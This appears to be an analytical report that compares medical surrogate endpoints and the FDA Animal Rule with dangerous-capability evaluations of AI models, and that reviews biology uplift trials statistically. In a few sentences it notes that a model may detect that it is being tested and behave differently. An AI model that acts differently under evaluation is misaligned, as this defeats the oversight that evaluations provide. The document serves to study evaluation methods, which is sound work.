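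Bias in the scoring is harder to fix. In Schultzberg's example, a language model acting as judge correctly identifies 90% of good answers from the old system but only 87% of those from the new one. This turns a real improvement of 2 percentage points into an apparent decline of 0.25 points. Scoring more answers makes the estimate more precise but doesn't remove the bias. A similar error could affect comparisons between AI models if one refuses, or detects that it is being tested, more often than the other.

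Schultzberg tried the full procedure on 183 headline changes from Upworthy, a media site that had tested headlines on its readers. A language model rated how clearly each headline told readers what they would get, and the true outcome was how often readers clicked. After correction for noise, the R² was only 0.023. The surrogate threshold effect was an improvement of 134 points on a scale that allows at most 100, so every headline had to go to an A/B test under the method. The result shows that an evaluation can be precise and still predict almost nothing about the outcome. It doesn't show that evaluations by language models are generally poor surrogates, since clear headlines are not necessarily tempting.

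Mixing different kinds of changes can produce the opposite error. Schultzberg constructs two classes of changes, each with an R² of zero. One class has higher average effects on both the score and the users, so combining them gives an R² of 0.81. Schultzberg regards comparisons across models of very different capability as the extreme case. An evaluation might correctly rank a 2026 model as more dangerous than a 2023 model and still not help judge whether this month's model is more dangerous than last month's.

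The evaluation may also stop working after the company begins to rely on it. Once high scores are enough to release a change, the company runs A/B tests only on changes with middling scores, and it no longer learns what the high-scoring ones do to users. Schultzberg simulates a company whose developers begin to produce changes that raise the score without helping users. The company had accepted a 10% risk that a released change would do harm, but that risk rises to 31%. Monitoring the remaining A/B tests reveals the problem in only 1.7% of simulations. If the company also runs A/B tests on a random 40% of the changes it would have released on their scores alone, it detects the problem in 96% of simulations.

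### What happens without outcomes

The methods from medicine and product testing carry over to dangerous capability evaluations quite neatly until one looks for the data:

| | Medicine | Product testing | Dangerous capability evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| What changes | Treatment | Version of the product | Access to a new model |
| Surrogate | Eyesight after six months | Rated clarity of a headline | Score on a proxy task |
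| True outcome | Eyesight after a year | Clicks | Catastrophic harm |
| Cases with an observed effect on both | 36 centres | 183 headlines | None |

The trial-level R² and the surrogate threshold effect both require observed values of β_i, and there are none for catastrophes. The noise correction doesn't help, because it can recover a relationship only from outcomes that were measured, even if imprecisely. Hsiao and Parast's method requires completed studies that measured the outcome, and Prentice's condition can't be checked without outcome data.

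Safeguards already prevent evaluators from seeing whether a model with alarming test results would have caused harm without them. Random audits are also an unacceptable way to find out, because a developer would have to randomly pick some of the models it considers dangerous, release them without safeguards and see whether an epidemic follows.

A developer could, however, check whether scores on written tests predict an intermediate outcome, such as how well novices do harmless laboratory work with a model's help. Laboratory studies are expensive, so developers now have good reason to run them only on models that score high on the written tests. If a developer also ran a study on a randomly chosen model that scored low, it might discover that the tests had begun to miss models that help novices. This would not show whether the scores predict real attacks, which a developer cannot check.

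### Correlating proxies with targets

*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, January 2026) proposes applying much the same statistics to proxy tasks. It defines uplift as a person's performance with an AI model divided by their performance with ordinary tools. Researchers would collect pairs of tasks, each made up of a safe proxy and the target task it represents. They would measure uplift on both tasks and rate how similar the two are on 18 features, such as the expertise and time they require. If uplift on the proxies correlates well enough with uplift on the targets, researchers could trust new proxies that are similar to their targets.

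Vaccaro and colleagues want proxies because measuring performance on the dangerous tasks is unethical, but their protocol requires measuring uplift on the target tasks, so it can work only if the targets are safe to study. In their worked example, the target is a plan for acquiring biological materials with both harmless and harmful uses. Researchers can study such a plan on paper, but it is another intermediate outcome, so a good correlation would show only that one safe task predicts another.

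In the example, a similarity of 0.78 also gives the proxy an 88% probability of being valid. Vaccaro and colleagues say they assumed the parameters behind this figure for illustration. With the same parameters, a proxy with a similarity of zero would have a 68% chance of being valid. Anyone using the formula would have to estimate the parameters from real pairs of tasks, but the paper lists only nine public evaluations of how much AI helps people with harmful tasks, five of which give an uplift figure.

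The paper's standard for a good correlation is low and inconsistent. In the main text, the threshold is an R² above 0.25, which means a correlation above 0.5. In the appendix, the recommended correlation is 0.25, which means an R² of about 0.06. A proxy that only just met the lower standard would reduce the typical error of a prediction by about 3%, and one that only just met the higher standard would reduce it by only about 13%.

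The protocol correlates uplift across pairs of tasks, which could show that the pairs where AI helps a lot with the proxy are also the pairs where it helps a lot with the target. But a developer deciding whether to release a model needs to know whether a new model with more uplift on a given proxy also has more uplift on its target. As in Schultzberg's proof, a relationship at one level doesn't guarantee a relationship at another. Researchers would need to test several models on the same pair of tasks, treating each model as the equivalent of a clinical trial.

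With these changes, the protocol would be worth running. It could show, for instance, whether written troubleshooting is a good surrogate for rescuing a failed culture of harmless cells. Extending the result to a real attack would still require assuming that the relationship holds for tasks nobody has measured.

### Paths that bypass the score

Researchers can reason about the causal role of a surrogate without outcome data. Molenberghs gives the example of diet and bowel cancer. A change of diet might reduce polyps, which can turn into cancer, but it might also affect cancer in ways that don't involve polyps. A researcher can draw these paths before running a trial and ask which of them bypass the surrogate.

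Prentice's condition suggests that evaluators could ask whether one of two models with the same score might still be more dangerous. For a virology test, this is clearly possible. One model might be better at getting an order past DNA screening, or might keep a discouraged beginner working on the project for months. Its weights might be public, so that users can remove its safeguards. The virology score doesn't measure any of these paths to harm. SecureBio's screening test covers the first, and evaluators could look for ways to test the others.

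A model that is good at virology may also reduce harm by helping researchers detect an outbreak or develop a vaccine sooner, so a higher score could come with less danger overall. Evaluators who look only for ways a model helps attackers will miss this, just as the doctors who prescribed flecainide considered the extra heartbeats it prevented and overlooked its other effects.

CAST also shows the limits of such reasoning, because the causal argument for suppressing extra beats was wrong. Even after the trial, the researchers could not explain why the drugs killed people. Philosophers of medicine often cite the case as a reason to trust statistics over mechanisms. But *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias?* describes an objection by the philosopher Bennett Holman, who thinks that the drug industry's sponsorship massively biased the case and that the case can't settle which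 kind of evidence is better. Evaluators of catastrophic risk have no outcome statistics, so for them the dispute matters mainly as a warning about who draws the diagram. A developer that wants to release a model has a reason to overlook the paths that its tests don't cover, and outsiders are more likely to point them out.

### Labels for AI evaluations

AI developers could also adopt the FDA's habit of grading surrogates by the evidence behind them. Each label would have to name the outcome and the users it applies to, since a surrogate that works in ovarian cancer may fail in breast cancer. The labels might look like this:

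| Grade | What it would require of an AI evaluation |
|---|---|
| Candidate | A plausible link to a step in the threat model |
| Reasonably likely | A strong case that the step is a bottleneck, with the bypassing paths stated and examined |
| Validated for an intermediate outcome | Several models whose scores predicted how much they helped people with harmless laboratory work |
| Validated for the catastrophe | Observed catastrophes, so no evaluation can reach it |

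OpenAI's four written tests of laboratory skill might count as reasonably likely surrogates for a model's ability to help novices in a laboratory, because OpenAI gives a reason to think that such skill is a main bottleneck. Labeling them this way would tell readers more than stating only that a model exceeded three of four thresholds.

Copying the requirement for a confirmatory trial would also be useful, with a deadline that the developer can't easily ignore. A developer that relied on a "reasonably likely" test could commit to a laboratory study by a fixed date, and downgrade the test if the study didn't take place. The FDA's overdue studies suggest that this commitment would achieve little without a penalty. A confirmatory trial could only concern an intermediate outcome, so medicine's closer parallel to the last row of the table is the FDA's separate route for drugs whose benefit nobody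 can ethically test in people.

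## Drugs approved on animal evidence because human trials are impossible

Researchers can't give volunteers anthrax, plague or nerve gas to find out whether a treatment saves them, and accidental cases are too rare for a proper trial. Since 2002, regulations called the Animal Rule have let the FDA approve such treatments on evidence that they work in animals. The FDA's *New Drug and Biological Drug Products* (2002) sets out the rule and the reasons for it.

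The FDA proposed its rule for approving drugs on animal evidence in 1999 and completed it after the anthrax attacks of 2001. The draft covered only treatments that improved on existing ones. The attacks led the FDA to drop this limit, because some patients might be allergic to the standard drug and supplies might run short. The rule applies only when a drug can't be approved in the ordinary way. Companies must still test safety in people, which they can usually do by giving healthy volunteers the drug without the poison.

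### The four conditions

To approve a drug on animal evidence, the FDA has to understand reasonably well how the toxic substance does its damage and how the drug prevents it. Normally, a drug that succeeds in human trials can win approval even if nobody knows why it works. The FDA points out that quinine and Jenner's smallpox vaccine both came before the germ theory of disease. Without a human trial, understanding the mechanism gives the regulator a reason to expect people to respond as the animals did.

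The drug must also work in more than one species whose response is expected to predict the human response. A commenter on the draft argued that independent studies in a single species could be enough. The FDA replied that repeating a study tests whether the finding is credible, while adding a second species makes it more likely that the finding applies to humans. The agency allows a single species when researchers understand that animal model well enough to predict human responses from it, which it expects mostly with drugs against infections.

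The animal studies must measure an outcome clearly related to the benefit patients want, generally survival or the prevention of serious illness. The company also needs enough data from animals and people to choose an effective human dose.

After approval, the company must study the drug in people as soon as this becomes feasible and ethical, which the FDA expects to happen only in an emergency. The company must include a plan for these studies in its application. If a study fails to confirm the benefit, or the company doesn't pursue it diligently, the FDA can withdraw the approval. Meanwhile, the company must tell patients on the label that the evidence of effectiveness comes only from animals.

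### Tecovirimat, from monkeys to people

The smallpox virus no longer exists outside laboratories, but governments worry that someone might use it as a weapon. Tecovirimat, a drug made by SIGA Technologies, blocks a protein that the virus needs to leave infected cells and spread through the body.

SIGA tested its smallpox drug, tecovirimat, against related viruses because it had no reliable animal model that used the smallpox virus itself, according to Pink Sheet's *SIGA's Smallpox Drug Tecovirimat Looks Primed For Smooth US FDA Panel Review*. *Assessment report* (2026), from the EU's medicines regulator, the EMA, lists six main studies, four in monkeys and two in rabbits. The monkeys received a lethal dose of mpox virus and the rabbits a lethal dose of rabbitpox. The Hospitalist reported that about 95% of treated monkeys survived, compared with 5% on placebo. Concluding that the drug would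 work in people with smallpox therefore required extrapolating from animals to humans and from related viruses to smallpox.

To choose a human dose, researchers compared levels of tecovirimat in the blood of animals and people. Body weight would have been a poor guide, since the lowest dose that kept 90% of animals alive was 10 mg per kilogram in monkeys and 40 mg in rabbits, according to *Epidemiology, Pathogenesis, and Treatment Options of Monkeypox*. EMA gives the protective level as 169 nanograms per millilitre at the low point between doses. ACCP, a society of clinical pharmacologists, reports in *FDA Approves TPOXX (Tecovirimat) for the Treatment of Human Smallpox Disease* that people who take 600 mg twice a day have a low point of about 587, three and a half times the protective level. SIGA also ran a placebo-controlled trial of this dose in 452 volunteers.

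The FDA approved tecovirimat for smallpox on July 13, 2018 (Science News, *FDA approves the first smallpox treatment*, 2018). The EU authorised it in 2022 for smallpox, mpox, cowpox and complications of smallpox vaccination.

### The mpox trials

Before the approval, researchers had considered testing tecovirimat on people with mpox, but outbreaks were infrequent and occurred where trials would be hard to run, according to *Effects of Treatment Delay on Efficacy of Tecovirimat*. Mpox then spread around the world in 2022.

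PALM007 took place at two hospitals in the Democratic Republic of Congo, where clade I, the more severe type of mpox virus, is endemic. Researchers randomly assigned 597 patients, with a median age of 11, to two weeks of tecovirimat or placebo. They counted the days until every skin lesion had scabbed over, peeled or healed. STOMP used a similar measure for the milder clade II. Its participants were mostly men, and they checked their own lesions each day. Patients at high risk knew they were receiving the drug and were not part of the randomised comparison. The organisers stopped STOMP early because it was unlikely to show a benefit.

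Two other trials, UNITY and PLATINUM-UK, also tested the drug against clade II. EMA's report gives these results:

| Trial | Patients randomised | Median days from first symptoms to treatment | Rate of recovery on the drug relative to placebo (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PALM007 | 597 | 6 | 1.13 (0.97 to 1.31) |
| STOMP | 413 | 8 | 0.98 (0.74 to 1.31) |
| UNITY | 480 | 9 | 1.02 (0.92 to 1.12) |
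| PLATINUM-UK | 35 | 7 | 0.93 (0.42 to 2.02) |

A ratio of 1 means the drug made no difference. In PALM007, the median time was seven days on tecovirimat and eight on placebo, a difference that could easily be due to chance. PLATINUM-UK recruited only 35 of a planned 500 patients, so its result adds little evidence.

In March 2026, EMA recommended that doctors stop using tecovirimat for mpox but kept the authorisation for smallpox.

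### How much the mpox results say about smallpox

The trials may have treated patients too late. In one of the original experiments, 83% of monkeys survived when treatment began four days after infection and 50% when it began after six days, while all the untreated monkeys died. Patients in the mpox trials started treatment six to nine days after their first symptoms, which is even longer after infection. In PALM007, patients who started within four days of their first symptoms did somewhat better (ratio 1.30, interval 0.97 to 1.73), but the researchers had not planned this analysis and the interval includes 1, which means no difference. Earlier treatment showed no such advantage in STOMP.

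Rössler, Aid and colleagues (2026), in *Early treatment with tecovirimat against mpox disease in cynomolgus macaques*, tested this explanation on 32 monkeys infected with clade II. They started treatment on day 2, 5 or 9, or not at all, with eight monkeys in each group. Treatment from day 2 largely prevented lesions, treatment from day 5 reduced them, and treatment from day 9 had little effect. However, the lesions cleared at about the same time in every group. If the same is true of people, the main measure in the human trials could have missed a real benefit.

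This study warrants caution because SIGA paid for it, SIGA employees helped to design and analyse it, and the staff counting lesions knew which monkeys had received the drug. It also came after the human trials had failed, when the company needed an explanation. But EMA's outside experts agreed that virus levels in the blood usually peak before lesions appear, which makes the explanation plausible.

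The mpox trials couldn't test the animal studies' main prediction, that the drug saves lives. Only 1.7% of patients in PALM007 died, according to NEJM Clinician. A trial would need about 5,500 patients for an 80% chance of detecting a halving of that rate. *Mpox in Europe, 2022–2026* (Sofos, Pana and Drikakis, 2026) adds that the drug remains untested in many of the patients most likely to need it, such as people with advanced HIV.

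These explanations don't fully resolve the problem. The monkeys in the original studies had the mpox virus, and the drug helped them even after lesions had developed. So the animal model apparently failed to predict how the drug would work in people against the same virus, yet EMA still relies on it for smallpox. In its *Scientific conclusions*, EMA replies that smallpox takes a different course, that doctors would treat it quickly in an outbreak, and that there are no negative human results for smallpox. The last point is weak because there can't be any human results unless smallpox returns.

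How much the failed mpox trials should lower our confidence in tecovirimat for smallpox depends on how likely a drug that works against smallpox was to fail them. Suppose, using invented numbers, that we were initially 80% confident that early treatment saves smallpox patients, and that a useless drug would fail the mpox trials 95% of the time. If a drug that works against smallpox had only a 10% chance of failing, our confidence should fall to about 30%. If late treatment and a poor outcome measure raised that chance to 60%, our confidence should fall only to about 72%. The second case seems closer to the truth, so EMA's decision to keep the drug approved for smallpox is reasonable. But anyone planning to treat smallpox patients late in the illness should be much less confident in the drug.

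### Carrying a marker to a new setting

Vaccine developers face a milder version of this problem. They often use a correlate of protection, an immune marker that predicts whether a vaccinated person will avoid a disease. For hepatitis B, studies of people exposed to the virus linked protection to an antibody level of 10 milli-international units per millilitre. Developers of newer vaccines can check whether recipients reach this level instead of waiting to see who falls ill.

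Regulators can also use a marker measured in animals to predict whether a drug will work in people. In 2000 the FDA approved the antibiotic ciprofloxacin for people who had inhaled anthrax, partly because the drug would reach blood levels in them at least as high as those associated with survival in animals. Doctors also knew that it cured other bacterial infections in people, including pneumonia.

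A marker is useful only if it predicts the same thing in the new setting. An antibody level that predicts protection from one vaccine may be a poor predictor for another that works mainly through immune cells. The tecovirimat results are also a reason for caution. Patients in PALM007 had about the same blood levels of the drug as healthy volunteers, so they had apparently reached the level that protected monkeys, yet they didn't recover significantly faster than patients given a placebo.

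### Applying the conditions to AI

For a dangerous capability evaluation, the threat model would take the place of the biological mechanism. A developer would need evidence for each step from the model's help to the harm, and evidence that the step is difficult without AI. OpenAI's hypothesis that laboratory skill is a bottleneck for novices is a start. Toxicologists can check a mechanism by poisoning an animal and examining its tissues, but developers have only a few past biological attacks to show them how an attacker would proceed.

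Different kinds of proxy task would take the place of different species. OpenAI's four written tests of laboratory skill are more like four studies in one species, because they would all mislead if written answers didn't carry over to practical work. A better set would combine a written test, an agentic task and a study of novices in a laboratory. Even these could share a flaw, as the monkey and rabbit studies did. In both species, the researchers knew when infection had occurred and could begin treatment early. In AI evaluations, testers might supply all the materials in every task and so never learn whether a model helps people obtain them. AI developers can't use the exception for a single well-understood animal model, because nobody has compared any proxy task with real attacks.

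The endpoint would be an intermediate outcome, such as whether a beginner manages to grow a harmless virus. This is more clearly related to the harm than the number of questions a model answers correctly. The endpoint would also have to capture the kind of help that matters. If a model mainly helps by keeping beginners from giving up, a study that measures only how quickly the successful ones finish will miss that effect, much as the mpox trials may have missed a reduction in lesions.

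For an AI model, the dose would be the amount and quality of access, including the time available, the tools, any extra training and whether the safeguards are on. Testers should have at least as much access as an attacker could get. SecureBio had less than three weeks with GPT-6.2 Astra before delivering its final report, while an attacker might have many months. Drug developers can compare doses in monkeys and people by measuring the drug in their blood, but AI evaluators have no equivalent measure. An hour with a model may help a virologist far more than a beginner, and better tools may make that hour more useful to both.

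Developers could more easily copy the duty to follow up. Before releasing a model, they could publish a plan for investigating incidents, stating which records they will keep, who may examine them, and how investigators will judge whether the model helped. Investigators could start with the five biological cases that Anthropic reported in 2026, asking which step each person was stuck on, whether the model got them past it, and whether the company's evaluations had predicted this. As with a drug, the results might lead a developer to withdraw the model, but the developer couldn't recall weights that people had already downloaded.

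### Where the comparison fails

The Animal Rule relies on real outcomes in another species. The untreated monkeys died, and most of those that received the drug early lived. AI evaluators have no substitute population in which they can cause the catastrophe and count the victims, so they have to use stand-ins for both the people involved and the outcome.

Drug companies and AI companies also have opposite incentives when they design tests. The FDA doesn't approve a drug if the animal study shows no benefit, so a drug company has good reason to design a study sensitive enough to detect one. An AI company may benefit from an insensitive evaluation, because it can release its model with fewer safeguards if the evaluation shows no danger. The FDA also makes the final decision on a drug, while AI companies mostly judge their own evaluations.

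Evidence about a drug can also stay useful for longer than an evaluation of an AI model. Anthrax and the human body have changed little since the FDA approved ciprofloxacin for anthrax in 2000, so the evidence from that time still applies. An AI developer may replace a model within months, and people may find better ways to use the old model after its evaluation.

The most serious difference is that attackers can adapt to the evaluation. Viruses adapt to drugs too, though EMA reports that fewer than 1% of mpox samples show resistance to tecovirimat, mostly from patients with severely weakened immune systems after long treatment. But viral mutations arise at random and the mechanism of anthrax poisoning is fixed, so neither depends on what the FDA publishes about its tests. An attacker can read a system card, learn which skill the developer regards as a bottleneck, and recruit someone who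 already has it or choose a different kind of attack. Even if five proxy tasks all correctly indicate that a model gives little help, the attacker may use a sixth route that no one tested.

The model may also recognise the test and behave differently, which no virus does in a clinical trial.

Evaluators can partly allow for adaptation by showing the finished set of proxy tasks to a separate team of experts and asking them to find a route to harm that the tasks don't cover. The evaluators would have to repeat this when new tools appear. If the experts find a route, the developer knows what to test next. If they find none, how reassuring the result is depends on how inventive the team is, which the developer could measure by first giving the team a set of tasks with a known gap.

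## Uplift trials and whether benchmark scores carry over to laboratory work

Uplift trials measure how much an AI model helps people with a task, either on paper or in a laboratory.

Uplift is a causal effect, so researchers decide at random who gets the model and compare the two groups' success rates. If p₁ is the rate with the model and p₀ is the rate without it, then

risk difference = p₁ − p₀

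risk ratio = p₁ / p₀

"Risk ratio" and "risk difference" are terms from medicine, and "risk" here means the chance of success. A model that raises success from 1% to 3% has a risk ratio of 3, but only two more people in every hundred succeed. One that raises it from 40% to 60% has a risk ratio of 1.5, and 20 more in every hundred succeed. Expected harm depends on the difference, which determines how many additional attempts succeed, but most published trials emphasise the ratio.

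### What a trial compares

The same model can show large or small uplift depending on the comparison group. OpenAI's High threshold compares a model with the tools available in 2021. Most trials compare a model with today's internet, without AI. A few compare a new model with an older one, which measures how much more the new model helps, but not how much either helps beyond a search engine.

A trial with the safeguards on tests the product as sold, while a trial with them off is closer to what someone could do with a stolen model or a successful jailbreak. The length of the trial also matters, since a participant with five hours has little chance to learn from mistakes. Researchers can either have experts mark a written plan or have participants carry out the work. Marking plans is cheaper but doesn't show whether they work.

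The early trials used written answers. In 2024 OpenAI tested 50 biologists with PhDs and 50 students on tasks related to creating a biological threat, using a version of GPT-4 with fewer restrictions. On a ten-point scale, the model improved accuracy by 0.88 points for the experts and 0.25 for the students, but neither gain was statistically significant. The research institute RAND found no significant difference in the viability of attack plans written with and without AI, according to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026). The two studies differed in size, and RAND's participants used public models that sometimes refused to help.

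### Larger gains on paper

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, tested 57 novices on eight sets of biology problems that can be solved at a computer. Ten people without science backgrounds answered written questions, alternating between the internet alone and the internet with AI. The other 47, who had science backgrounds and could program, mostly did one longer task each under one of the two conditions. Participants had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks. The models were from 2025 and included OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

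The headline result is that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without it (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). But this figure is an odds ratio, which compares the odds of success, p/(1 − p), in the two groups and exaggerates the risk ratio when success is fairly common. The effect is still large. Accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, a risk ratio of about 3.5 and a risk difference of about 12 percentage points.

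Novices with AI also beat experts on three of the four tests for which expert scores were available. On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices with AI scored 27.7%, experts 22.2%, and novices without AI 5.1%. But this doesn't show that the novices had become as good as virologists, because the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question and the novices had ample time.

The AI models often scored higher alone than the novices using them did. On a molecular biology test, the best model scored 49% by itself, while novices with AI scored 25%. An evaluator who predicted the users' performance from the model's own score would have greatly overestimated it. Among the AI users, 83% tried to check the models' answers rather than simply accepting them.

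The main exception was Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many fields, on which novices with AI scored 28% and the best model alone scored 21%. Zhang and colleagues suggest that people add more on open-ended problems. Another possible explanation is that some participants had found the questions online, which led the researchers to stop collecting data on that test early.

AI also helps experts write better plans. Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview reports a trial with 33 participants in which PhD-level biologists planning a catastrophic biological scenario averaged 0.64 with AI and 0.37 with the internet alone. The difference was significant, but the assessors judged no plan fully viable. Anthropic's 2025 trial of Claude Opus 4.5 found a 1.97-fold gain for experts planning how to reconstruct a virus.

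### A trial with no internet-only group

Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a trial that compared Beam, an open-weight model, with Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model. Before releasing Beam, the company gave 20 people without science degrees five hours to write a plan for reconstructing a historical pandemic virus. Ten used Beam and ten used Kimi K3. An expert then marked the plans.

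The average score was 0.4 with Beam and 6.6 with Kimi K3. Nine of the ten Beam users and eight of the ten Kimi users scored zero. One Kimi user scored 56, about 85% of that group's total. On its own, Beam scored 61% on a test of practical knowledge about human pathogens, compared with an expert reference score of 31%. So a model can score about twice as high as experts on written questions even when nearly all of its inexperienced users fail to write a plan that earns any marks.

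Reflection AI concludes that neither model gives novices material uplift, but the trial can't show this because it had no group working without AI. It can only compare the two models, and ten people per group are too few to do that precisely. The company also calls the score of 56 an outlier. That is fair when comparing averages, but the rare user who gets far is the one who matters for misuse, so the developer should find out whether that participant was unusually able or lucky, or had found a better way to use the model.

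Beam also refuses more high-risk biology requests than most open models, which may explain part of its lower score. That part of the difference might disappear once users remove the refusals.

### From the desk to the laboratory

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) reports a pilot with ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory who had no laboratory experience. Over about three days, each tried to insert a piece of DNA into bacteria and get them to produce a harmless protein. On the first attempt, three of the five people with ChatGPT o1 succeeded, compared with one of the five who had only the internet. If the model made no difference, a gap at least this large in its favour would occur about 26% of the time.

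The results after a second attempt are unclear. The paper describes one further success in the internet group, which would make two, but gives the total as three. The researchers also helped people who were stuck, so the final success rates are weak evidence of what the participants could have done alone.

Active Site, a nonprofit that measures what AI can do in synthetic biology, ran a much larger trial in the summer of 2025. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the results. The 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, had no more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. The researchers randomly assigned 77 to use AI and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. Everyone could attend 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks.

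The participants had five tasks: measuring small volumes of liquid, growing human cells, assembling DNA, producing a harmless virus, and measuring RNA. The middle three tasks formed the core of the workflow, which models how a laboratory makes a virus from a genetic sequence. The researchers supplied a working laboratory and told participants what to achieve, but participants had to find their own methods and pick materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. They couldn't ask anyone for help, even on internet forums.

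The AI group could use all the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google without their safety classifiers. Both groups had four hours of training in using AI before the trial. The scientists who assessed the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

| Task | With AI | Internet only | Risk ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring liquids | 82% | 78% | 1.05 (0.89 to 1.25) |
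| Growing cells | 69% | 55% | 1.25 (0.97 to 1.62) |
| Assembling DNA | 16% | 18% | 0.85 (0.42 to 1.69) |
| Producing a harmless virus | 18% | 12% | 1.54 (0.72 to 3.29) |
| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% | 1.58 (0.57 to 4.43) |
| **All three core tasks** | **5.2%** | **6.6%** | **0.79 (0.24 to 2.62)** |

Four people with AI and five without it completed all three core tasks. AI showed no benefit on this outcome, which the researchers had named in advance as the most important.

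The best evidence that AI helped comes from growing cells. People with AI reached the goal about six days sooner on average and needed fewer attempts. Among participants who attended nearly every session, 80% succeeded with AI and 63% without it, a statistically significant difference. But this comparison excludes people who dropped out, and the researchers didn't adjust for testing several outcomes.

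### Pooling the tasks and counting the steps

Because so few people finished the harder tasks, Hong and colleagues added an unplanned analysis that combines all five tasks in one statistical model, allowing for differences in task difficulty and participant skill. They estimate that AI multiplies the success rate on a typical task of this kind by 1.42 (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62), with an 85.5% probability that AI helps at all.

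A gain of this size could matter more over several steps. If AI multiplied success by 1.42 at each of three independent steps, it would multiply success at the whole sequence by 1.42³, or about 2.9. The trial doesn't support such a large effect, since the same statistical model estimates a ratio of 1.32 for the three core tasks, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35. But an attack might have many more than three steps, so a developer shouldn't dismiss a gain per step just because it is modest.

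The researchers also divided the last four tasks into 22 smaller steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. This is weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be, because anyone who completes a late step has also completed the earlier ones, so a few more people getting far in the AI group would put it ahead on many steps at once. A better analysis, based on how far each person got, gives a probability of between 81% and 96%, depending on the task, that AI users tended to get further.

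Some of the steps, such as starting a task or requesting materials, also required little skill. In the DNA task, the AI group requested materials sooner than the internet group, but the two groups requested the correct ones at about the same rate. AI may therefore have helped people get started without making them much more likely to be right.

### How many participants a trial needs

The trial was much too small for the success rates that resulted. Hong and colleagues had expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to complete the core tasks. Outside forecasters expected lower rates, but still a clear benefit from AI.

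The usual approximation for the number of people needed in each group is

n = (z_α + z_β)² × [p₀(1 − p₀) + p₁(1 − p₁)] / (p₁ − p₀)²

Here z_α depends on how often the researchers are willing to report an effect that isn't there, and z_β depends on the trial's power, which is how often they want it to detect a real effect. Hong and colleagues used a one-sided 5% test, so z_α is 1.645, and wanted 90% power, so z_β is 1.282. With the rates they expected, the formula gives about 72 people per group, close to the 75 they planned for.

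If the true success rate without AI is 6.6%, a trial needs about 250 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling to 13.2%, or about 350 for a 90% chance. The table shows how quickly the required group size grows as success becomes rarer.

| Success without AI | Success with AI | People per group for 80% power |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 40% | 62 |
| 10% | 20% | 155 |
| 6.6% | 13.2% | 250 |
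| 1% | 2% | 1,825 |

Hong and colleagues calculate that their trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The lack of a significant difference therefore doesn't mean that AI had no effect.

The trial's results exclude the absolute gain that the researchers had planned for but are compatible with the relative gain. The 95% interval for the risk difference runs from −9.9 to 6.9 percentage points, well below the planned gain of 21.6 points. But the planned rates also imply a risk ratio of 2.15, and the interval for the ratio extends to 2.62. Reporting only that AI "didn't help", or only that a 2.6-fold effect remains possible, leaves out part of this result.

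Researchers disagree about whether such trials should aim for statistical power. Romero-Severson and colleagues argue that people and laboratories vary too much for formal hypothesis tests, and that researchers should instead record in detail how participants use the model. They would also choose a task that very few people can complete without AI, so that AI has room to help. But as the table shows, the effect is very hard to measure when success is rare. A better compromise is a task that about half the participants can complete, or one with several objectively marked stages. They are right that detailed records are valuable, however, as a later analysis of the larger trial showed.

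### Where the novices went wrong

In November 2026, researchers from SecureBio and RAND reviewed the AI group's conversations and laboratory notebooks (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026, *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*). In the DNA task, participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA from a collection and a suitable method for joining them before doing any bench work. This is a computational problem, so a good model should be able to help.

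Many people requested several materials, including the correct ones, and then used the wrong ones. The original analysis counted requests, and 56 of the 60 people who requested materials had requested the correct ones. Because only 12 completed the task, most people seemed to have known what to do but lacked the manual skill. The new analysis counts what each person used in the last attempt.

| What happened to the 77 people with AI | Number |
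|---|---|
| Requested no materials | 17 |
| Used the wrong pieces of DNA | 27 |
| Used the right pieces but the wrong method | 4 |
| Used the right pieces and method, but failed in the laboratory | 17 |
| Succeeded | 12 |

Thirty-three people had the right pieces, and only 29 of them also had the right method. The success rate at the bench could therefore be as high as 41% (12 of 29), compared with 21% (12 of 56) under the original count. With so few people, the 95% interval for the higher figure is wide, from about 26% to 59%. Rodriguez and colleagues conclude that the models' mistakes may explain part of the low uplift.

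The 41% probably overstates how often the others would have succeeded with a correct design, because people who chose the right DNA may also have been more careful or more able, and so better at the bench work. On the optimistic assumption that all 60 people who requested materials had received and followed correct advice, and that 41% of them had then succeeded, there would have been about 25 successes out of 77, or 32%, compared with 18% in the internet group. A difference of that size would have been visible in this trial.

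In mid-2025, models were already scoring above experts on written virology questions, yet they often gave wrong advice on a problem that needed no laboratory skill. The usual explanation for the gap between benchmark scores and laboratory results is that reading can't replace practice. The analysis suggests another explanation, which is that beginners leave out details, such as the DNA sequence, that the experts who write benchmark questions would include.

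Rodriguez and colleagues say that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and cope better with poor prompts. This is a good reason to expect more uplift from current models than from those in the trial, but it doesn't measure uplift, because a participant might still ignore good advice or fail to carry it out.

### Tacit knowledge

The analysis bears on an older dispute about tacit knowledge. If biology depends heavily on skills and judgement that are hard to write down, most beginners would be unable to do the work even with a model that gave perfect written answers.

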